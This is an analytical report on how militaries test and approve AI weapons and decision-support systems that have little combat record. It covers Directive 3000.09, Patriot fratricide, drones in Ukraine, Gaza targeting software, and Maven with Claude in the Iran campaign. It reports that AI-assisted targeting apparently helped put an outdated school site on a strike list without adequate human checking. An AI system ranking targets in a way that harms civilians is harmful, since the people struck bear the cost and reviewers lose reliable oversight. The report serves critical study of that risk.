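# Testing and fielding military AI systems that have little operational history

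## What operational history is, and why military AI has little of it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in imagery, guide weapons, sort intelligence and suggest courses of action to commanders. Before a combat unit receives such a system, someone has to judge how reliable it is. For older kinds of equipment, such as trucks and howitzers, that judgement rests on both tests and experience, because new models resemble earlier ones and armies have decades of reports on how those broke down. Most military AI has test results but very little record of use in the field.

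Operational history is the record of a system's performance in real use, including the number of uses, the errors and the conditions. Without the number of uses, nobody can calculate an error rate. Three wrong strikes in ten launches would be a far higher rate than three in ten thousand, but a list of accidents would look the same in both cases. The record must include errors nobody complained about, so someone has to check what the weapon hit. It must also cover more than malfunctions. In the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, "failure" covers human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as faulty code. The conditions include terrain, weather, jamming and the mix of vehicles in the area.

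A usable record also states which version of the software was running. The Pentagon now requires something similar in ordinary programming. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The guidance covers how programmers build software and does not require anyone to log what a weapon did.

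Operational history starts with fielding, which the directive's glossary separates from testing, exercises and experiments. A prototype counts as fielded once a unit has it for operational use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes a contest in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Such a contest is a test, so the agent still had no operational history afterward.

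Testing and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. In developmental testing, engineers compare the system with its specification. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it under conditions close to combat. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need done. Suppose a contract requires a target recogniser to label 95 per cent of a set of test images correctly. The recogniser could pass verification by meeting that requirement and still fail validation because it can't recognise vehicles under camouflage nets, which none of the images showed. The Department of Defense directive requires all of these activities but defines none of them.

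### The systems at issue

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Track records often don't carry over between types either, because what counts as a "use" or an "error" depends on the type.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides. Such systems date back to the 1970s, but current ones learn patterns from data instead of running on hand-built decision trees. Their errors are hard to count because a bad recommendation that an officer rejects causes no damage and often goes unrecorded. A general-purpose language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to answer almost any kind of request, has no fixed task. Vendors advertise these models for drafting reports and briefings,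 and a good record at that work is weak evidence that they can rank targets well.

An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, without an instruction for each step. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer on a network of AI agents for commanders, with "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". But an agent may complete dozens of steps before a person looks at the result, and an early mistake can lead to a final recommendation that still looks plausible. A record of scores for the final output alone will not show which step went wrong.

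Autonomous weapons are the type of military AI with the most developed definitions. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still search for, track and identify targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as an operator selected the target. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. So a missile that an operator sends against one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a missile programmed to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

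Many people classify the same weapons by whether the human is in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (able to watch and stop the weapon) or out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses this scheme and treats supervised weapons as separate from autonomous ones, while in the directive they are a subset of autonomous weapons. The number of autonomous weapons in service therefore depends on which text is used to count them.

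The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, defines them as weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The American definition depends on what the operator does after activation, while the campaigners' definition depends on what the choice of target is based on. The two definitions classify most weapons the same way but may differ on some. A landmine with a sensor, for example, arguably fits the campaigners' definition, but the American directive excludes mines by name. A treaty could settle the definition, but the November 2026 conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate one. States agreed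 only to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

In the United States, the argument is about software. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets should itself count as a weapon system once it can select and engage targets without a human. This seems right, since otherwise the tests and approvals would cover the drone but not the program that chose its target. But they also offer a looser definition, which would extend the directive to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", and much staff software might fit that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous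 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, takes the milder view that the definitions need an update.

The definition in the 2012 directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, used the term "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human", but the change is minor because its glossary still defines an operator as a person. A larger revision may be coming, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. No updated version was publicly known by early December.

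### An invented example

This paragraph uses an invented example, a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives on it. While the radio link holds, an operator watches the video and picks the target. When jamming or terrain cuts the link, onboard software searches a preset area, classifies the vehicles in the camera image and attacks one that it classifies as armoured. The munition is then an autonomous weapon, because the operator has not selected the particular vehicle it attacks. Its worst error is to strike something other than an armoured vehicle, such as a bus, a tractor or an ambulance, whereas missing a tank only wastes a munition. Striking a friendly tank would also be a disaster, but the software recognises only the type of vehicle and not its owner, so commanders have to prevent this by choosing where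 and when to launch. The fielding authority, the official or commander who decides whether a system may go into operations, must decide whether units may use the munition. In the United States, three senior officials would have to approve it. The authority must also set the operating envelope, meaning the places, times, target types and conditions for which the approval holds. Many test reports are available for these decisions, but the munition has never been launched in combat.

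### Why the record is thin

Wars are rare, and they differ from one another. A munition can spend most of its service life in a depot and then be used in a single campaign, against one enemy, in one landscape. Its performance there depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. On a front line that civilians have left, nearly every large vehicle may be military. In a town where civilians remain, the same software encounters buses and delivery vans all day, so it is more likely to strike the wrong target even though the software hasn't changed. A new war can bring a large distribution shift, the engineering term for a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and what it encounters in use.

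Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. This experience is of limited use for judging autonomous weapons, because it is spread across around 400 types of drone and mostly concerns human pilots, some of them with AI aids for navigation or target recognition. A typical strike still takes three to six people for one small piloted drone. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, but later in the same paper they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements are hard to reconcile, and if specialists on this war cannot say plainly whether such weapons are in use, nobody is likely to have an error rate for them soon.

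Until recently, American purchasing had also produced little operational history. The National Academies' committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, with the possible exception of classified ones. Of the 80 Air Force projects involving AI in April 2021, 74 used research and development money. Buying has since sped up, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its software for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme of record. That status affects how the software is funded and managed, but does not show how often it is wrong.

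When armed forces do use these systems, they classify the results or never count them. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has lethal autonomous weapons, though Congress now requires a yearly report to its defence committees on their approval and deployment. Wood and colleagues had to rely on educated guesses about the more secret systems in their survey. The Pentagon has not published even its revised targeting doctrine, which is unclassified, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

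Secrecy is mostly a problem for outsiders, since a fielding authority can read classified reports, but results that nobody collected are unavailable to everyone. The invented munition, for example, destroys itself and its camera on impact, often behind enemy lines where no one can inspect the wreck. Its autonomous mode begins when the radio link fails, so the launches that matter most for judging the software send back no video. Most of the record will come from strikes that another drone happened to film, and there is no reason to think those strikes are typical.

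Software changes between uses. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is sensible, because a unit that finds a dangerous fault wants it corrected within days. But each correction creates a new version with its own record, and how much of the old record still applies depends on the change. A new radio driver probably does not affect target recognition, whereas retraining the recogniser on fresh images can alter its output on any image, even those it used to classify correctly. The directive therefore calls for further testing after changes, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. These tests provide new test evidence, but combat evidence for the new version has to accumulate from nothing. Suppose units launch 240 of the invented munitions in a year, observers establish what half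 of them hit, and the developers issue four versions at even intervals. A year of heavy use then yields about 30 known results per version.

Enemies also adapt, and an effective weapon gives them a reason to. The directive calls for confidence that weapons function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of. Crews hang nets over their tanks, build decoys, or weld on panels to make the tanks look like lorries. The munition's developers may respond by lowering the software's threshold for classifying a vehicle as armoured, and the new version will detect more disguised tanks but also hit more real lorries. The earlier version's good record, even if accurate, would then mislead anyone who relied on it to predict how the new version will perform.

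Airliners and cars have much better operational histories than military AI. Airliners of one type fly similar routes every day, in configurations that regulators control, and when one crashes, investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings. Cars cover enormous distances on public roads, and police and insurers count the collisions. The difference is one of degree, because carmakers also change their software and roads vary. Still, next year's traffic will look much like this year's, and few people alter roads to deceive cars.

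Military aircraft lack that volume of routine use, but their testers have been able to draw on about 70 years of settled flight-testing practice, by the National Academies' count. The committee thought the test community was not starting from scratch with AI, but that existing procedures do not carry over directly to software that learns from data, gives probabilistic outputs and whose reasoning is hidden. The officials who must decide on the invented munition therefore have no long record of use to consult and no testing tradition old enough to compensate for that lack.

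## What combat use so far shows and does not show

Armed forces have used related systems many thousands of times in recent wars, and officials who must decide on a new weapon will look first at that record. Four cases dominate the discussion: Patriot air defence in Iraq in 2003, drones in Ukraine that steer themselves in the last stretch of flight, Israel's target-recommendation software in Gaza, and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Judging each case requires knowing how many times the system was used, what counted as an error, and who did the counting. It also requires knowing which version was running, what the enemy was doing, and what people or an older weapon would have achieved in the same place. Public documents contain most of this information for Patriot but little of it for the newer systems.

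### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American system of radars and launchers that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In 2003 its software followed rules written by engineers, not learned from data, so few people would call it AI today. But it classified objects by itself and needed little human input to fire, and its errors are unusually well documented.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary of its classified report. Patriot had misidentified one of the jets as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. According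 to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. Patriot therefore made two or three errors, depending on whether tracking a friendly aircraft as a threat counts as one.

Patriot did well against the ballistic missiles it was sent to stop. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of the 1991 war, did not break up in flight, so the result might not hold against a more capable enemy.

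How bad the two shootdowns look depends on what they are compared with. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, and called it unacceptable. An Army officer quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* used sorties instead. He said that coalition aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties by mid-April and that Patriot had left about 99.8 percent of them alone, though two shootdowns in 15,800 sorties would leave 99.99 percent. The Board later counted 41,000 flights and 60 Patriot fire units, and reasoned that there were millions of occasions when a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft.

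| Two shootdowns divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18 percent |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | about 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row multiplies 41,000 flights by 60 units, as though every flight had passed every unit once. The result is only a rough guide, because most flights never came near most units, while a radar could observe the same aircraft many times.

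All three rates are correct, but they are useful to different people. A pilot cares about the risk per flight. A commander deciding whether to let the system fire automatically needs to know what share of its targets will be friendly, which depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are around. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would have raised about eight false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly half of its alarms would have been false. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, hardly any of the same software's alarms would be false.

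Patriot's designers had prepared for a war with heavy missile attacks. The Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would make sense in such a war. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

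Some of the trouble was also known before the war. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but this system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. A fielding authority in 2002 could therefore have learned about this weakness from exercises. The war did show how the weakness combined with automatic firing, poor communications and crowded skies, although the Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The data fell short even though investigators had only three incidents to explain and the forces on both sides of each were friendly.

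### Drones in Ukraine

The record in Ukraine is far larger and much less orderly. Most of the drones there are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the onboard camera. Jamming can cut the video or the controls just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch, even if the link fails. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive because the pilot still chooses the target. A strike of this kind is evidence that software can follow a vehicle a person has picked, but much weaker evidence that it can find the right vehicle by itself, as the invented munition must.

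Nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian armies can say what share of their strikes uses terminal guidance. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year and that the vast majority are "far from autonomous". A growing number of drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which removes one of the main reasons for giving them autonomy. A count of "AI drones" would depend on whether it included every drone with a target-tracking chip or only those whose pilots had switched it on.

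Estimates of hit rates for first-person-view drones in Ukraine vary widely. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a Royal United Services Institute study, reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian drones of this type failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team on the Ukrainian side, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. He estimated that drones did something no other available weapon could have done in only a single-digit percentage of missions.

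Jajcay's figures cover one team, but he says what he counted, which is rare. The most-quoted claim for autonomy is harder to check. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If so, a unit that used five to ten drones for each hit would now need one or two. But no public count of launches allows outsiders to test this. The size of the gain also depends on the starting rate, since 75 percent is five times 15 percent but less than double the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved by hand. The comparison may also be uneven, because units with the best drones may have the best pilots, and pilots can lock on only to a target they can already see.

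A Ukrainian manufacturer gives a lower figure. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He has a commercial reason to give a higher number, so his estimate deserves some weight. It need not contradict Bondar. If software locks on to 45 percent of targets and 75 percent of those attacks succeed, a supplier could truthfully advertise a 75 percent hit rate while the drones hit only 34 percent of the targets their pilots wanted to hit.

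A good lock-on rate in a laboratory would not show that a drone can lock on as reliably in combat. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Drones have limited power and space, and the best hardware is too expensive for a cheap drone that explodes on its first use.

All of these figures measure how often drones miss. They don't separate a drone that crashed in a field from one that followed the wrong vehicle, and a drone that struck a farmer's lorry might even be recorded as a hit. Nobody has published how often these munitions attack the wrong target, which is the most important figure for a weapon meant to tell tanks from buses. Units have little reason to record it where few civilians remain.

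### Target recommendation in Gaza

Israel's software in Gaza has produced the best-known accuracy figure for any military AI, but the army disputes that the software performs the task that the figure measures. The main account is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI during the war. They described a program called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

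The officers put the software's accuracy at about 90 percent. According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked and found that roughly nine in ten were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to use the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure that the person was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would have been nearly useless for catching civilians mistaken for militants, since a male teacher marked by mistake would pass it every time.

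If the sample's 10 percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. This is not a count of people killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The real number of wrong entries could have been higher or lower, since a sample of several hundred leaves a margin of a few percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that, according to officers, the score needed for a person to count as a target changed, and on days when targets ran short they attacked people with lower scores. An error rate measured at one threshold does not carry over to a lower one.

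The 90 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They presumably compared the output with other intelligence files, which can be wrong in the same way as the data the software used. One of Abraham's sources said that the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, they would have scored some rescue workers as correct. The figure concerns only the identity of the person marked. A militant's entry would still count as accurate if the bomb killed his family along with him or fell on a house he had already left.

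The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, denying that it used any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two descriptions may partly overlap, since a program that combines many sources about a person can easily produce a ranking. They conflict on how officers used the output, and outsiders can't resolve that conflict without the army's records. The army has published no error rate of its own, so the 90 percent figure rests on anonymous testimony about an unpublished check.

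The Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings to attack, has no accuracy figure, not even a disputed one. The army has publicly acknowledged the system and praised its speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military's targeting software had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where staff had previously produced about 50 a year. Intelligence officers surely made mistakes too, so a fair judgement of either system would also need their error rate, but no such comparison is public.

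### The campaign against Iran

American forces went further than Israel's by using a general-purpose language model in planning strikes. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's model Claude. Military Times describes Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, has said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

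An analysis in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, says that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times reports that the software generated "hundreds" of coordinates on a day when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The first account implies that nearly every target that day came from the software, but if the second is right, analysts may have listed many of them years earlier.

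War on the Rocks reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days, while Steckler reports 13,000 targets struck. These are different measures, because one target can take several strikes, but both average about 340 a day. Steckler also cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. The campaign's daily average was far below that stated capacity.

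The only public accuracy figure for Maven predates the war. War on the Rocks reports that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the system correctly identified 60 percent of objects as of 2024, while human analysts doing the same task identified 84 percent. The 40 percent error rate does not imply that 40 percent of the 13,000 strikes went wrong, because recognising an object in an image is only one step towards a strike, people review the results, and many military sites are already in databases. The software has also changed since 2024, and War on the Rocks adds that the Pentagon has no independent means of measuring whether the gap with human analysts has closed. An error rate for Claude's rankings would first need a definition of a wrong ranking, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

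The command also had too few people left to check thousands of strikes for errors. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Even a perfect first day would also be weak evidence of performance against an enemy that had begun to move and hide, because planners chose that day's targets to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

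### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Unnamed officials have alleged that AI played a role in the strike, but no official finding has established this.

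The United States had published nothing from its inquiry into the Iran school strike by early December. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial military review had found by early March that American forces were probably responsible, and that Democratic senators demanded the full findings in July. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials called the inquiry nearly complete, while the Pentagon maintained that it was still under way. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike.

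Officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg the fullest account so far. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017 and a painted football pitch in 2018. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 the site, still listed as a military facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours had taken minutes, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. It is unclear why some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information.

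Even if this account is accurate, it remains unclear whether Maven itself moved the school up the list or staff did so while using it. It is also unclear whether anyone skipped a check because they believed the software had already made it. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The officials' complaint that people relied too heavily on AI suggests this happened, but Bloomberg's account includes no document or named witness to confirm it.

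Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame because people had supplied the outdated information. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. This is right, but a choice between blaming "the humans" and "the AI" is too crude. Software that passes on a wrong database entry hasn't malfunctioned, so a count of software faults would leave out the error even if it led to the destruction of a school. This is a good reason to count errors across the whole process, including people and databases, as the American directive's broad meaning of "failure" already suggests.

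The Straits Times and The New Indian Express both report that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but both take this from Bloomberg. All three articles therefore rely on the same anonymous officials and should not be counted as separate testimony.

A UN fact-finding mission investigated the strike separately and reported in September. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because American forces had failed to verify the target and acted recklessly. Its account of the intelligence differs somewhat from Bloomberg's. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes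 in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but the software's role would be different if the target came from a tip about one man's whereabouts rather than an old entry in a list of bases.

Palantir has since changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that Minab was not the only bad entry. No public figures show how many entries the new function has checked, flagged or missed, so outsiders cannot calculate its error rate either.

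### What heavy use is evidence of

Armies keep using these systems during wars, and supporters can fairly take that as a sign that they work, because units under fire are unlikely to keep using equipment that fails. Continued use is also evidence that the systems can operate at scale, with ordinary crews, for weeks at a time.

Heavy combat use tends to weed out weapons that miss, but a weapon that reliably hits the wrong targets can stay in service for a long time because often nobody on the user's side finds out. A pilot whose drone misses a tank knows within seconds, and a unit that sees this every day will look for a different drone. By contrast, a house looks much the same after a strike whether or not a militant was inside, and officers who have moved on to the next name on a list have no reason to go back and check. The Patriot shootdowns came to light because the victims were friendly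 airmen whose own forces noticed at once that they were gone.

The official deciding on the hypothetical munition could reasonably expect its software to keep a vehicle in view through the end of a dive while the enemy jams the link, because pilots in Ukraine already rely on software to do this. The four wars provide no usable estimate of how likely it is that the vehicle is a bus.

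## The rules a system must pass before it is fielded

Because there is so little combat evidence, the official who decides on a new autonomous weapon must rely mostly on tests and on the people who review them. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets out how that review works. President Trump ordered an update in June, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It was due by 3 September but has not been published, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide. The Pentagon may already be using a new version internally, since NDTV reported that it quietly approved its targeting doctrine in April.

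### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
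- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. The exemption for defensive weapons makes some sense, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles and an operator can still intervene. But an automatic Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify for the exemption, and Patriot batteries supervised by operators shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

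The hypothetical loitering munition needs senior review because the directive requires it for any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Its developers might try to avoid the review by keeping the software and instructing crews never to use the autonomous mode. Tan observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. One of his examples is Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the munition entered service under such an instruction, a commander would still need senior approval to switch on the autonomous mode later.

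The developers might also argue that the operator has already selected a group of targets. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether drones that then hunt for the tanks one by one still count as semi-autonomous. They probably shouldn't, because the software would have to decide which tanks in the area had belonged to the original formation.

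### What the reviewers check

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying, joins them for the review before fielding. Formal development begins at a decision called Milestone B in the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review in others, so a company can build and try out prototypes before these officials review the weapon.

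| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows enough of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and area of attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures | Safeguards and a monitoring scheme are in place |
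| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the system and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Operators have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| Ethical principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

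The list for the review before fielding no longer includes risk to non-targets as a separate item, even though test results first become available at that stage. Reviewers are supposed to look for that risk in the results, because the directive requires testing to reflect the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. This means an attack on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. For the munition, the tests should cover buses and ambulances. But a hurried reviewer could go through the list and approve a file with hundreds of trials on tanks and only a handful on civilian traffic.

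The Pentagon's chief tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, does not sign either approval. The director sets standards for realistic testing, approves operational test plans for major programmes and others under the office's oversight, and evaluates whether those weapons met the standards. The office has a representative on the working group that advises the three signatories. The signatories may approve a weapon even if the director considers the testing inadequate.

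Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" and attempts to hack the weapon. Testers must also examine each new operating state, the directive's term for a system's status at a given moment. The munition has one state in which an operator guides it and another in which it searches alone. Suppose it waits ten seconds after losing the link before it starts searching, and an update shortens the wait to two. The recogniser would be the same, but brief radio interruptions would start many more autonomous searches. Under the directive, changes in how a system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

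All this work must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as expected and is robust enough to minimise failures. The directive does not attach a number to that phrase. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The standard of testing also depends on the possible consequences of an error. These principles are reasonable, but they would not help a reviewer decide whether the munition needs 50 trials without a strike on a bus or 5,000.

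A single pass mark would suit few weapons, because an error rate that is acceptable for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea might be intolerable for a munition used over a town. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself. It could at least have required each programme to write down its own threshold before testing began. Without a threshold set in advance, officials can decide after seeing the results that they are good enough.

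For system safety, the directive refers designers to Military Standard 882E, an older Pentagon method for rating hazards by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. On the example scale in its appendix, a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand counts as "remote", and a remote chance of killing someone is still a serious risk. Officials can use these figures to rank hazards, but testers cannot use them to work out how many trials they need. The standard also cautions that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data, so for software it prescribes how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the code. This approach can uncover mistakes in handwritten code, but it is less useful for a recogniser that learned from images, because nobody can read through the learned parameters and find the one that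 makes it mistake a bus for an armoured carrier.

### Changes, waivers and the critics

Senior approval applies to a particular version of a weapon. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially", so that it falls outside the earlier approval, it has to go through both reviews again. The directive does not define "substantially". If each of the munition's four yearly software versions counted as a substantial change, senior officials would have to review it eight times a year. If none did, a series of seemingly minor updates could make the software very different from the version they approved. Reviewers could limit this by comparing each new version with the last one they approved, instead of with the version just before it.

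In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews at the request of any one of four senior officials. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply under a waiver, but none of the three officials would have to judge whether the munition's test results were good enough.

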